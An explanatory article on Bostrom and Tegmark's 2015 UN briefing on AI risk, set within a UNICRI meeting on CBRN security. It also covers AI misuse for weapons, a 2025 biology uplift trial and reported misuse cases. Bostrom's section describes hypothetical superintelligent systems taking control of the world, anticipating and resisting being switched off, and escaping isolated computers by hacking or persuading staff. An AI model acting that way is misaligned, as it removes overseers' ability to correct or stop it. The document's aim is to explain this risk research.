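# Nick Bostrom and Max Tegmark's briefing on AI risk at the United Nations, October 2015

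## The meeting of 7 October 2015 and who organised it

On 7 October 2015, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark briefed diplomats at United Nations Headquarters in New York on the risks of artificial intelligence, including the risk from machines far more capable than people. Their briefing was part of a longer meeting on how countries prepare for accidents, crimes and attacks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) materials. Georgia's Permanent Mission to the UN organised the meeting with the United Nations Interregional Crime and Justice Research Institute (UNICRI).

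The meeting's long title began with national action plans for CBRN materials, went on to international security, and only at the end mentioned "the Emergence of Artificial Intelligence". *CBRN National Action Plans* (2015), UNICRI's short notice of the event, reports 130 participants from more than 65 countries, about a third of the UN's membership. That figure covers the whole meeting, and nobody seems to have published how many people attended the AI part.

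### What a side event is

The meeting was what diplomats call a side event, which a state or an agency holds alongside a UN session to inform any delegates who choose to come. Those present take no decisions. Anyone who wanted to use UN premises that autumn needed a national mission or a UN department or office as sponsor, according to *Calendar of Events for First Committee 2015* (2015), a list from Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the UN. Bostrom and Tegmark were therefore guests, and the meeting dealt mainly with their hosts' business.

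Sponsors use side events to announce plans. At a follow-up meeting in the autumn of 2016, the Georgian and Philippine ambassadors said that they and their partners planned to issue a joint statement in the First Committee, the General Assembly's committee for disarmament and international security. They also promised a draft resolution for the Assembly's 2017 session, according to UNICRI's *The UN Group of Friends on Chemical, Biological, Radiological and Nuclear (CBRN)* (2016). Neither step could happen at the side event itself, because anything with formal weight had to go through the Assembly or one of its committees.

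Bostrom and Tegmark did not address the General Assembly, although some later descriptions could suggest that they did. UNICRI lists the 2015 meeting under the Assembly's 70th session, and UNICRI adviser Irakli Beridze (2016) put the two professors under the heading "At the General Assembly" in a set of slides, *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics at the United Nations*. The Assembly was in session at the time and met in the same complex.

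### The plans, and why Georgia was the host

CBRN is a wider category than weapons of mass destruction. The Global Partnership, a group of states that works against trafficking in such materials, uses the term in *CBRN Security* for both weaponised and non-weaponised materials. The term covers a radiation source missing from a hospital as well as a nerve-gas attack. UNICRI also includes risks of natural origin, such as disease outbreaks.

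The action plans came out of the CBRN Centres of Excellence initiative, which the European Union launched in 2010 and funds. Amiranashvili (2026), in *International Cooperation in the Chemical, Biological, Radiological and Nuclear Field*, describes it as a network of governments. Each partner country appoints a contact official and forms a national team, and each of eight regions has a secretariat. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre supplies technical advice. UNICRI sets up the secretariats, helps countries draft their plans, and uses the UN's diplomatic contacts to persuade governments to join. The budget was €109 million for 2009–2013 and €130 million for 2014–2020. The network had more than 50 partner countries at the time of the New York meeting and 63 by 2026.

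A CBRN National Action Plan is a country's list of priorities for preventing and handling CBRN incidents. The national team draws it up, the government adopts it, and the country can then turn its priorities into project proposals for donors. Nineteen days after the side event, EU governments used the Council of the European Union's *Council conclusions on European Court of Auditors' Special Report No 17/2014* (2015) to urge the Commission to promote plans in every partner country and use them to choose future projects. They were replying to auditors who had judged that the initiative could work and wanted partner countries to take more ownership of it. A partner country presenting its own plan to other governments in New York is a fair example of that ownership.

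Georgia had an obvious claim to that role. Its government adopted a national strategy on CBRN threats on 14 February 2014, and the council that coordinates its ministries approved an action plan for 2015–2019 on 10 March 2015. According to UNICRI's *Official Approval of the Georgian CBRN National Action Plan* (2015), Georgia was the first partner country to officially adopt such a plan. The Philippines, Morocco and Cambodia had already drafted plans, which their representatives presented in New York the previous autumn, as the Ministry of Internal Affairs of Georgia reported.

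Georgia also had a practical reason to care. Five days after the side event, the Georgian diplomat Inga Kanchaveli told another committee of the Assembly about several recent attempts to smuggle nuclear and radioactive materials through the fifth of Georgia's territory that it regards as occupied (*Measures to eliminate international terrorism*, 2015). In a speech published by Georgia's Ministry of Internal Affairs, Giorgi Mghebrishvili, a Georgian interior minister, likewise blamed the country's location for the illegal trade.

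The 2015 meeting was the second of its kind. Georgia and UNICRI had held a side event on 29 October 2014 called *CBRN National Action Plans: Meeting the Challenges of International Security*, a title that did not mention AI. UNICRI's *High-level Side Event at the Sixty-ninth Session* (2014) lists speakers from the Georgian government, the EU's diplomatic service, UNICRI, the UN Secretary-General's office and the Security Council committee that oversees Resolution 1540, which obliges states to keep weapons of mass destruction out of the hands of terrorists and other non-state groups. Georgia presented its plan there more than four months before its council approved it. According to the Ministry of Internal Affairs of Georgia, it then took the plan to The Hague and Geneva in December 2014 and to Munich in April 2015. The organisers returned to New York in October 2015 with an established format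 and a finished plan, and they added AI to the agenda.

Nothing the organisers published makes clear who proposed the new item, but UNICRI is the likelier source. It was starting a programme on AI and robotics that year. According to a biography from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, Beridze initiated that programme and organised high-level events at the General Assembly. The Georgian ministry's accounts of its CBRN work in 2014 and 2015 do not mention AI.

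Lourdes Yparraguirre, the Philippine ambassador, read out a joint statement in which Georgia, Morocco and the Philippines founded a UN Group of Friends of CBRN Risk Mitigation and Security Governance. This was the day's diplomatic news, and it had nothing to do with AI either. In UN usage, a group of friends is an informal set of states that promotes one subject. All three founders host regional secretariats of the Centres of Excellence. In the United Nations' *PHL Teams Up with Morocco and Georgia to Form UN Group* (2015), the Philippine mission listed the group's purposes as raising CBRN topics in the UN and the Security Council, building states' capacity and promoting Resolution 1540. The group had 14 members by the autumn of 2016.

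### The speakers and their terms

Nick Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute, a University of Oxford research group that studied threats to humanity's long-term future. His 2014 book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* had brought AI risk to readers well beyond academic philosophy.

Max Tegmark was a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded in 2014 that tries to steer powerful technologies away from extreme, large-scale risks. In the year before the briefing, he had joined the physicists Stephen Hawking and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell in a public warning against complacency about superintelligent machines. He wrote afterwards in a short post, *AI safety at the United Nations* (Tegmark, 2015), that he had never been to the UN before.

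*Superintelligence* means an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it outperforms humans only at chess.

An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The second part covers futures in which people survive but can never recover what they have lost. According to the technology news site Gizmodo, Bostrom gave the delegates a similar definition but referred to "Earth-originating intelligent life" instead of the usual "humanity". Under his wording, the extinction of *Homo sapiens* would not by itself meet the definition if some worthwhile successor carried on.

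The *control problem* is the problem of ensuring that a superintelligent system does what its makers intend. It is narrower than AI safety in general. A machine that helps a terrorist with an attack poses no control problem, because it is doing what its user wants. The distinction would have been easy to miss at a meeting on CBRN security, where the usual worry is who gets hold of dangerous things.

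### Running order

Neither a programme for the meeting nor a full list of speakers seems to be public. The recording is a partial substitute, because UNICRI and Tegmark both published times at which to start watching.

| Time in the recording | What begins | Who gives the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1:49:54 | The AI part of the meeting | UNICRI |
| 1:54:40 | Tegmark's talk | Tegmark |
| 2:14:30 | Bostrom's talk | Tegmark |

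On these figures, the AI part began after almost two hours of other business, less any empty footage at the start of the video. Tegmark began nearly five minutes later, presumably after an introduction. He had at most 19 minutes and 50 seconds, including any handover to Bostrom. The times do not show how long Bostrom spoke or whether delegates asked questions.

The published accounts name some of the speakers from the first two hours. Yparraguirre read the joint statement. Felix Villasanta, who headed the Philippine president's commission against organised crime, gave one of the keynote speeches and described how his country was carrying out its action plan. He reported that the Philippine Congress had passed a bill to control trade in strategic goods, which awaited the president's signature. According to the Philippine mission's notice, he added that the country would revisit the plan if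 necessary in light of threats from new technologies. In the published accounts, this is the closest a government representative came to linking the two halves of the meeting, and the remark did not single out AI. Cindy Smith, UNICRI's director, spoke about the deliberate misuse of new breakthroughs, though UNICRI does not say at what point in the meeting. The notices do not name a Georgian speaker, but Georgia's ambassador, Kaha Imnadze, had opened the 2014 event and may well have done so again.

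AI kept its late slot the following year. In its list of recordings UNICRI directs viewers of the 2016 side event to 1:55:46.

### The date and the record

The meeting took place on 7 October 2015, although Gizmodo dated it to 14 October. UNICRI and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute both give 7 October, and the Philippine mission dated its own account the same day. The institute took part of its notice almost word for word from UNICRI's, so those two sources are not fully independent. The Oxford Martin School, which housed the institute, published *Nick Bostrom sets out threats from future technologies at UN meeting* (2015) on Monday 12 October. That item placed the event "last week", which rules out 14 October.

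The calendar of side events is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. The First Committee opened on 8 October and had its first side event on the 9th, according to UNRCPD's *First Committee Side Event on Cyber and Autonomous Weapons organised by UNIDIR* (2015). For 14 October, Reaching Critical Will listed only an American event on verifying nuclear disarmament, but organisers had to ask to be listed, so an absence proves little. Tegmark posted the video on 14 October, and Gizmodo probably mistook that date for the date of the meeting.

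The surviving records are the UN's webcast and a few short texts: notices from UNICRI, the two Oxford bodies and the Philippine mission, a post of a few lines by Tegmark, and the Gizmodo article, which appears to be the only press report. No transcript seems to be public. The texts differ considerably on what the meeting was about. UNICRI's notice describes the AI briefing without naming either speaker, and the Philippine mission's notice omits the briefing. The Future of Life Institute, looking back on its year, called the meeting "a United Nations event about AI safety", though that describes perhaps only the last part of the recording.

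Bostrom's remarks were reported more fully than Tegmark's. Gizmodo and the Oxford Martin School between them quoted him on existential risk and the control problem, and Gizmodo summarised his recommendations. There is no direct quotation of what Tegmark said at the meeting. The lines Gizmodo printed next to his name, about machines outsmarting financial markets and out-manipulating human leaders, come from a 2014 warning he signed with Hawking, Russell and Wilczek. Readers who want to know what he told the delegates have to watch the video.

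## The hosts' view: AI as a tool for criminals and terrorists

UNICRI studies crime, and it approached AI as a tool that criminals and terrorists might use to do harm. This worry about misuse is different from the worry about loss of control, in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. Misuse requires only a working tool and someone willing to do harm with it, so the concern does not depend on machines becoming smarter than people.

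### UNICRI's argument

UNICRI made its whole argument in one paragraph of its notice of the meeting and a short statement by its director, Cindy Smith. Smith began with the idea that new technology can be used well or badly, telling the delegates that human progress had created opportunities "with an equal potential of being wisely or improperly exploited". The argument doesn't require the potential to be equal, since a technology that did far more good than harm could still be worth protecting from misuse. UNICRI also took the benefits seriously. In his slides from November 2016, Beridze suggested that AI could help small producers find the best markets and help health officials predict disease outbreaks, and that robots could inspect contaminated sites in place of people.

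UNICRI then focused on harmful uses in its own field. It wrote that AI and autonomous robotics had "considerable appeal" for terrorist organisations and other non-state actors who wanted to exploit CBRN materials, mainly because autonomous systems could deliver them. It did not elaborate, but a machine could carry dangerous material to a target without exposing a human carrier to injury or arrest.

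Smith also argued that no country or region could make progress and stay safe on its own, so governments had "paradoxically to look beyond their own borders" to protect their citizens. The Centres of Excellence network, which the delegates had been hearing about for much of the meeting, was based on the same reasoning. On this view, AI was another hazard that crosses borders and calls for shared information.

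UNICRI concluded that a comprehensive understanding of the technology was "a critical first step" towards developing it responsibly and limiting future misuse, and said that its new programme would prompt people to consider the risks. It did not say what should follow that first step, and it did not propose a rule, a treaty or a limit on what anyone could build.

### The drone incidents

UNICRI came closest to offering evidence of the danger in Beridze's slides. For military technology, he counted a few unmanned aircraft and no ground robots in 2003, and tens of thousands of each in 2016. Under the heading "New Risks?" he gave two civilian cases. In April 2015, a drone carrying radioactive material landed on the roof of the Japanese prime minister's office in Tokyo. Between October 2014 and February 2015, the French authorities reported several night flights by drones over nuclear facilities,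 which prompted a British nuclear expert to warn that Britain's nuclear sites were at serious risk of terrorist attacks involving drones.

Both incidents happened before the New York meeting, though its published accounts do not mention them. They are better evidence about drones than about AI, because Beridze did not describe either type of drone as autonomous and a person can fly one by remote control. In Tokyo, somebody put radioactive material on the roof of the prime minister's office, which suggests that this kind of delivery did not require AI. The French flights raised a different problem, because the hazardous material was already inside the sites and Beridze did not report any on board the drones.

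Autonomy would add to the danger if it let an attacker stay further away or let a few people operate many machines. UNICRI may have had something like this in mind, but it did not argue it in its notices. Its 2015 claim about AI was a forecast, which it supported with examples of an older technology.

### What UNICRI did next

UNICRI held a similar briefing in The Hague on 30 November 2015, less than eight weeks after the one in New York. The audience came from member countries of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons, and the event ran alongside their annual conference. UNICRI organised it with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the convention, and the Hague Security Delta, a Dutch network of security firms and public bodies.

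According to UNICRI's *Emerging Technologies and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2015), the OPCW's deputy head, Hamid Ali Rao, pointed out that autonomous machines could detect chemicals in places too dangerous for inspectors. Experts warned that the same advances exposed security gaps, many of them poorly understood, that criminals or terrorists could exploit. These points matched the argument made at the New York meeting, with chemical examples. The participants also recognised that, in the longer term, progress towards artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most kinds of task) or superintelligence might pose risks "of an existential nature". UNICRI's notice of the New York meeting contains no such statement, although Bostrom and Tegmark spoke at that meeting.

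A possible explanation is in the preliminary programme, Hague Security Delta's *Conference of States Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2015). Beridze had ten minutes to speak on dual use, meaning technology with both peaceful and harmful applications. A speaker from "FLI/FHI", presumably Tegmark's Future of Life Institute or Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, had the next ten minutes to discuss future directions. The organisers also planned a live drone display over lunch. They wanted the institutes' point of view represented again, but they had yet to confirm the speaker, and it is unclear whether anyone from either institute came.

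The Group of Friends that came out of the October meeting soon took up AI. On 7 December 2015 its chair, the Georgian ambassador Kaha Imnadze, spoke in New York of "enhancing international awareness of the current and future capabilities" of AI and autonomous robotics, as Beridze quoted him. UNICRI had described the aim of the October briefing in almost the same words. AI had not been among the group's stated purposes two months earlier, and the wording suggests that UNICRI introduced it.

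UNICRI also ran a training course on AI and robotics for media professionals on 23 and 24 March 2016 at the Clingendael Institute, a Dutch centre for international relations. A workshop for media and security professionals followed at the University of Cambridge in February 2017.

The New York side event returned in autumn 2016 under a title that did not mention AI, *CBRN Risk Mitigation in the context of Combatting Terrorism*. More than 120 delegates came, according to UNICRI, whose notice repeats the point about autonomous delivery in nearly the same words as the year before. The outside experts were different this time, and came from the FBI, a British defence laboratory, Yale University and two companies, one of them the quantum-computing firm 1QBit. They discussed AI alongside very small drones, biological security and cyber security, and the notice does not mention superintelligence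 or existential risk. Beridze still raised existential risk that November, in a slide headed "An Existential Risk?" that came directly after the drone incidents.

Smith announced a UN centre on AI and robotics in The Hague at the autumn 2016 meeting, a year after the New York briefing. UNICRI dates her announcement to 29 September 2016, although the same page lists the side event under October. She said the centre aimed to improve understanding of risks and benefits so that officials would "commence discussion" of possible solutions. On 7 September 2017, Smith and the Dutch ambassador Johan van der Werff signed the agreement establishing the centre, with support from the Dutch foreign ministry and the city of The Hague.

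In its announcement of the agreement, UNICRI (2017) says its AI programme began in 2014. UNICRI's undated page *Centre on Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* gives early 2015. Both dates are before Bostrom and Tegmark's briefing, so the briefing cannot have prompted the programme.

### The Centre in 2026

The undated page already linked the new Centre to "the perspective of crime and security". It covered algorithmic bias, privacy and the use of force by machines. It also included a social concern missing from the 2015 notice, that automation might put many people out of work and the resulting instability might raise crime, with developing countries worst affected. The Centre's main audience was to be government officials.

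Nine years on, the work is mostly about policing. UNICRI's *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* (2026) lists eight priority areas. Two concern threats: the malicious use of AI by criminals and terrorist groups, and deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings of people. The other six concern the authorities' own use of AI, for instance in facial recognition, counter-terrorism, courts and prisons, and investigations of online child sexual abuse. The Centre trains police officers and has published a toolkit to help forces adopt AI responsibly.

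Superintelligence is not on the list. The list may be incomplete, since the page calls its entries "some" of the Centre's priorities, but the description of the Centre's purpose also suggests that superintelligence is not a priority. It divides the dangers between malicious people who misuse AI and legitimate users who misapply it, so a person is at fault in both cases. The page comes closest to describing a machine acting on its own when it mentions unforeseen outcomes from the autonomous use of force.

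The list also does not name CBRN materials, the subject that brought AI into the 2015 meeting. They may still fall under malicious use by terrorists, but the Centre no longer gives them a separate heading.

### From delivering weapons to making them

Officials who work on CBRN weapons still worry about how the weapons could be delivered, but they now also worry that AI could help people make them. In October 2024 representatives of several disarmament bodies spoke alongside the First Committee in New York, and the defence news site C4ISRNET reported their remarks. Hong Li of the OPCW warned that cheap commercial drones could easily be adapted to deliver chemical weapons, much as UNICRI had argued in 2015. Li also said that chatbots might make it easier for terrorists or hostile states to find instructions for making such weapons. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, saw a similar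 danger in combining AI with other new technologies. The OPCW set up a temporary working group on AI, due to begin work in 2025.

This is still an argument about misuse, but it gives AI a larger role. A drone is useful only to a group that already has the material, while a chatbot that gave reliable advice could help a group earlier, when it still lacks the skill. The argument is weaker for nuclear and radiological weapons, because the hardest thing to get is usually the material, which a chatbot cannot provide. Most of the recent research concerns biology.

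Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI gives beginners that skill. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading AI models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that normally block dangerous requests switched off. The other 76 could use only the internet. Everyone worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their five tasks stood in for the steps of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The people who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

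The main measure was how many participants completed the three core tasks. Almost nobody did, and AI made no significant difference.

| Completed the core tasks | With AI and the internet | With the internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Prediction by experts and skilled forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The percentages in the bottom row represent four and five people. Other measures were more favorable to AI. In growing and maintaining cells, an ordinary laboratory skill, 69% of the AI group succeeded against 55% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. At 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, a larger share of the AI group got that far. When they pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range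 ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI lowered the chance of success, to 2.62.

This seems to be partly because laboratory work is hard to learn from text. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The models often gave wrong answers on the most technical task, and a beginner would have trouble noticing. People who used AI more did not do better on the cell task, and the AI group came to see AI as less helpful over the eight weeks.

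The trial is stronger evidence against a huge effect than against a smaller one. With so few successes, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so it cannot show whether a beginner could manage a whole project. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI companies, helped fund the trial and had a seat on its advisory board, though the funders had no authority over the design.

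The most serious limit is the age of the models. Participants used those available between June and August 2025, and Hong and colleagues warned against treating their result as a worst case. A statement from Anthropic in September 2026 supports that warning. ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its 2025 models "were well below the threshold" for giving a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous biological research. Its examples included Claude Opus 4, which participants in the trial could use. Anthropic said it could no longer give the same assurance for its current models.

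Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 is the safety report released with the model on 22 September. It treats the model as having reached Anthropic's lower threshold for chemical and biological risk, which concerns existing weapons, but not the higher one, which concerns new weapons. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside review of an earlier Anthropic model, explains that a model at the lower threshold could significantly help people with a basic technical background to create, obtain and deploy known chemical or biological weapons. Deploying them involves the delivery problem that UNICRI started with.

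The trial and the classification do not directly contradict each other. Hong and colleagues measured what beginners achieved in hands-on laboratory work in 2025, while Anthropic relied largely on its own tests to judge what a newer model could do and decide how carefully to treat it. A company has reason to be cautious in such a judgement, but also a commercial reason not to be too cautious. MCNAIR urged Anthropic to run more tests with human participants and to have outsiders independently assess the risk. That seems right, since repeating the laboratory trial with current models would be more informative than another round of written questions.

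### Cases of suspected misuse

There are now real cases, although they do not quite match what UNICRI described. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and biological misuse is one of its seven categories. According to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*, the report includes five biological case studies. In one, ABC News reported, the company's systems blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research might have led to better vaccines but could also have made a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous.

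The people in these cases were researchers. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that Anthropic withheld their names and countries partly because it was unsure of their aims. Anthropic did say they had disguised the purpose of their work and got around controls that block users from certain regions. That is suspicious, but it is far from proof that anyone was building a weapon. The newspaper also concluded from the context that the Houthi militia was involved in a separate, non-biological case in Yemen. An armed group of that kind is closer to the non-state actors UNICRI had in mind.

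Readers also can't tell from the cases how common such attempts are. Anthropic can report only what it notices on its own systems, and it chose these examples because they were notable. None of the biological cases involved its most capable models.

They do support Smith's point about borders, since users in one country could reach an American company's models even when that company had tried to block them. They fit her remedy of informing governments less well, because Anthropic itself detected the activity, banned the accounts and tightened its filters, though it also shared intelligence with the authorities "where appropriate".

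## The speakers' view: superintelligence and the unsolved control problem

Bostrom and Tegmark worried that nobody would be able to control AI once it was far more intelligent than people, while UNICRI worried about who might get hold of it. In a 2014 warning that Gizmodo quoted in its report of the meeting, Tegmark and his co-authors had already written that AI's short-term impact depends on who controls it, and its long-term impact on whether anyone can control it.

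### Bostrom's argument

Gizmodo's account of Bostrom's talk presents his points out of order, but they form a single argument that starts with existential risk in general.

"All the really big existential risks are in the anthropogenic category," Bostrom told the delegates, meaning that people cause them. He argued that humans had already survived earthquakes, plagues and asteroid strikes, but that this century would bring dangers they had never faced, mostly from technologies that did not exist yet.

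Humanity's survival so far is some evidence that natural disasters are unlikely to wipe it out. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. If natural disasters had a 1% chance of killing everyone in any given century, the chance of getting this far would be about two in a billion. But Bostrom pointed out to the journalist Raffi Khatchadourian that nobody can look back on their own extinction, so survivors always find a clean record, however lucky they have been. Khatchadourian (2015) also noted in *The Doomsday Invention*, his *New Yorker* profile of Bostrom, that NASA's searches had found no significant comet or asteroid heading for Earth, which is further evidence of low natural risk.

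A new technology has no record of either kind. In 1942 the physicist Robert Oppenheimer worried that an atomic explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, and his colleagues had to settle the question by calculation. Bostrom's first point is therefore a good reason to study future technologies, but it doesn't show that AI in particular is dangerous.

Bostrom's argument also depended on the claim that there are "plausible scenarios in which superintelligent systems become very powerful". Gizmodo does not report the scenarios, but Bostrom explained why he thought them plausible in a TED talk from the same year, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* He argued that the fate of chimpanzees depends mostly on what humans do, even though a chimpanzee is about twice as strong as a fit human, pound for pound. The changes that separate the two brains were relatively minor, since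 evolution had only about 250,000 generations to make them. Machines could go much further, because transistors switch billions of times a second, compared with perhaps 200 firings for a neuron, and a computer can fill a warehouse while a brain has to fit inside a skull.

These comparisons make it hard to believe that human intelligence is the ceiling. They are much less informative about how quickly anyone could build a more intelligent system, or how much power it would have at first, when it might still depend on people to run its equipment. Bostrom spoke of plausible scenarios and made no prediction, which left room for this uncertainty.

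### Why the obvious solutions fail

Bostrom added that the solutions that "immediately spring to people's minds" fail on closer examination, which leaves the control problem unsolved. Gizmodo reported no examples, but he had given several in the TED talk.

Suppose the makers of an AI give it the goal of making people smile. While the system is weak, it does useful or amusing things, and the goal looks like a good choice. A superintelligent system could achieve the goal more effectively by taking control of the world and putting electrodes into people's faces to hold them in a constant grin. The goal is the same, but the system now has options its makers never considered, so its good behaviour while it was weak told them little about what it would do later.

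Bostrom treats intelligence as skill in reaching a goal, whatever the goal is. A machine that is intelligent in this sense could understand that its makers didn't want this outcome and still pursue the goal they specified. He called his own cases cartoon examples. They show that intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals, but not how often a real training process would produce bad ones.

He also doubted that people could rely on an off switch. They may have come to depend on the system by the time they want to stop it, and an intelligent opponent can see the attempt coming. He asked why the Neanderthals had not flicked the off switch on humans. Confining the system to an isolated computer could fail too, since human hackers already find software bugs and talk employees into handing over their passwords. Both objections depend on the machine being much better at strategy than its keepers. Against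 a system only slightly more capable than people, an off switch and an isolated computer might work well enough to be worth having.

Bostrom favored building a system that uses its intelligence to learn what people value and is motivated to act accordingly. He said he was "fairly optimistic" that this could work. It would be difficult because the machine's values would have to match human ones in every new situation, including those in which nobody could easily check.

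Bostrom concluded his argument to the UN by saying that control methods have to exist before superintelligent systems do, according to Gizmodo's summary. In his TED talk, he described the danger as somebody working out how to build superintelligence before anybody has worked out how to make it safe. He also conceded that some of the safety work might have to wait until engineers knew what kind of machine they were dealing with.

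How much this matters depends on how quickly AI goes from human level to superintelligence. In *A Difficult Topic*, a short essay for the website Edge, Bostrom (2015) wrote that this step would most likely be quicker than the step from the AI of the time to human level. If he was right, there would be little time to learn from mistakes. If the step instead took decades, developers could test their control methods on a series of intermediate systems, and the case for solving everything early would be weaker.

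### What Tegmark thought in 2015

The only view Gizmodo attributes to Tegmark at the meeting, which it also attributes to Bostrom, is that AI could change society in profoundly positive ways but could also get out of control quickly. Tegmark's essay for Edge, *Let's Get Prepared!* (2015), is the best guide to his thinking that year, though he may have told the delegates something different.

Tegmark, a physicist, argued that a brain is a collection of particles arranged to act as a powerful computer, and that no law of physics forbids a better arrangement. Humans control tigers because humans are smarter, so a species that gives up its place as the smartest might give up control too. A machine would not have to be malevolent to harm people, just as people who build a hydroelectric dam can destroy an anthill without hating ants.

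Tegmark and Bostrom agreed up to this point, though Tegmark's list of questions was wider and began with what happens to people when machines replace them at work. In his view, people first get a technology to work and then learn to live with it, as they did with fire, which came before fire extinguishers and safety codes. He thought that learning to live with a technology became more important as technologies became more powerful, and he grouped AI with nuclear energy and synthetic biology. If he used that grouping at the briefing, delegates at a CBRN meeting would have found it familiar.

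### The four recommendations

Bostrom ended his talk by recommending a field of research devoted to the control problem, one that would attract top mathematicians and computer scientists. He also called for close collaboration between AI safety researchers and AI developers, and asked everyone involved to build what he called the common good principle into all long-range AI projects.

Bostrom's other statements from 2015 explain the emphasis on recruitment. In *A Difficult Topic* he argued for starting at once, both to make some progress on the problem and to have first-rate people already in place when its nature became clearer. He did not think anyone knew yet which line of research would succeed. According to the grant-maker Open Philanthropy's interview notes, *A conversation with Dr. Nick Bostrom, May 4, 2015* (2015), he suggested that funders might do better to choose capable people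 than promising projects.

The same notes also cover the risk that bringing talent into AI could speed up the dangerous technology. Bostrom considered what would happen if 100 talented people joined AI safety and another 100 joined AI development. He thought the result would be clearly good on balance because safety was a much smaller field, so the recruits would increase its capacity enormously and that of development only moderately. The reasoning is sound for equal numbers, but if development attracts many more recruits than safety does, the advantage shrinks and could disappear.

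The common good principle, from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, is that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity "and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals". It allows private profit. Bostrom suggested that a company could comply by promising to distribute its profits in the usual way up to some very high ceiling, such as a trillion dollars a year, and to share anything above that with everyone. He wanted people to adopt the principle early, since they agree more easily to share a prize when nobody knows who will win it. He presented the principle as a moral norm with no means of enforcement.

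As Gizmodo reported them, the recommendations included no treaty, regulation or limit on research, which is a little surprising in a speech to diplomats. At least one person who discussed the video online at the time was puzzled that Bostrom had given the speech. This person recalled him saying that policy could help with other existential risks but could do little for AI at that stage, except perhaps provide more funding. The recommendations fit that view quite well, since three concern research, which governments can fund, and the fourth is a principle they could endorse without regulating anything.

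Gizmodo's own reaction was warm. It thought superintelligence might be decades away, said it was never too early to start, and congratulated everyone involved.

### Was it too early?

Many AI researchers disagreed. Edward Feigenbaum, an emeritus professor at Stanford, told Khatchadourian that "it is ridiculous to talk about such things so early" and thought AI was "eons away". Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, said that nobody responsible would expect "anything remotely like A.I." within five to ten years. He meant machines with something like human intelligence, since simpler AI was already in wide use.

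Etzioni's position was the more careful. He accepted that his field would one day have to face deep philosophical questions, and he had once written a brief paper on them, but he had concluded that the problem was too remote to think about productively. This is a better objection than distance alone because, even if the stakes are enormous, early work is no use when the people doing it cannot tell what they are working on.

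Someone could think superintelligence is very far off and still find Bostrom's argument about control convincing. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, told Bostrom that he expected AI "no sooner than 2070". But when Khatchadourian asked him about control, Hinton said that less intelligent things did not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones.

Bostrom and Tegmark replied that nobody knew the date. Bostrom had surveyed leading AI experts on when there would be an even chance of machines that could do almost any job at least as well as an adult human. The median answer was 2040 or 2050, depending on the group. Tegmark wrote that most of the AI researchers at a conference he hosted in January 2015 put the odds of human-level AI in their lifetimes above 50%. People who attend a conference on the future of AI are not a random sample, and Khatchadourian called such surveys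 unscientific. Still, Bostrom and Tegmark only needed to show that human-level AI was too likely to ignore. In a post about Khatchadourian's article, the Future of Life Institute (2015) accepted that many experts expected to wait at least a couple more decades, but argued for considering safety long before then.

Stuart Russell, who had signed the 2014 warning with Tegmark, made the point with a story from physics. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard read the remark in the newspapers, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that experts can be badly wrong about what is close. But it is a selected case, and AI researchers have also expected progress too soon. Those who founded the field in 1955 expected significant advances from a single summer's work.

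More recent evidence favored Russell. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio, an MIT researcher, predicted that it would take at least twenty years of basic research before machines could describe the content of an image. A month later, Google announced a system that wrote captions for photographs.

The other half of the reply was that the stakes are high. David McAllester, who led a panel on long-term risks at an earlier meeting of AI researchers, said he was uncomfortable claiming to be 99% certain that the next fifty years would be safe. Brundage (2015) had criticisms of Bostrom's book in a review, *Taking superintelligence seriously*, but agreed that people could no longer simply ignore the risk.

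Etzioni's forecast of nothing "remotely like A.I." within ten years underestimated progress. By the time it ran out in November 2025, general-purpose AI models could help with almost any kind of intellectual work, though no one has yet built a superintelligence. Feigenbaum's "eons" now look very unlikely. The survey's dates of 2040 and 2050 and Hinton's 2070 are still in the future, so they could prove too early or too late.

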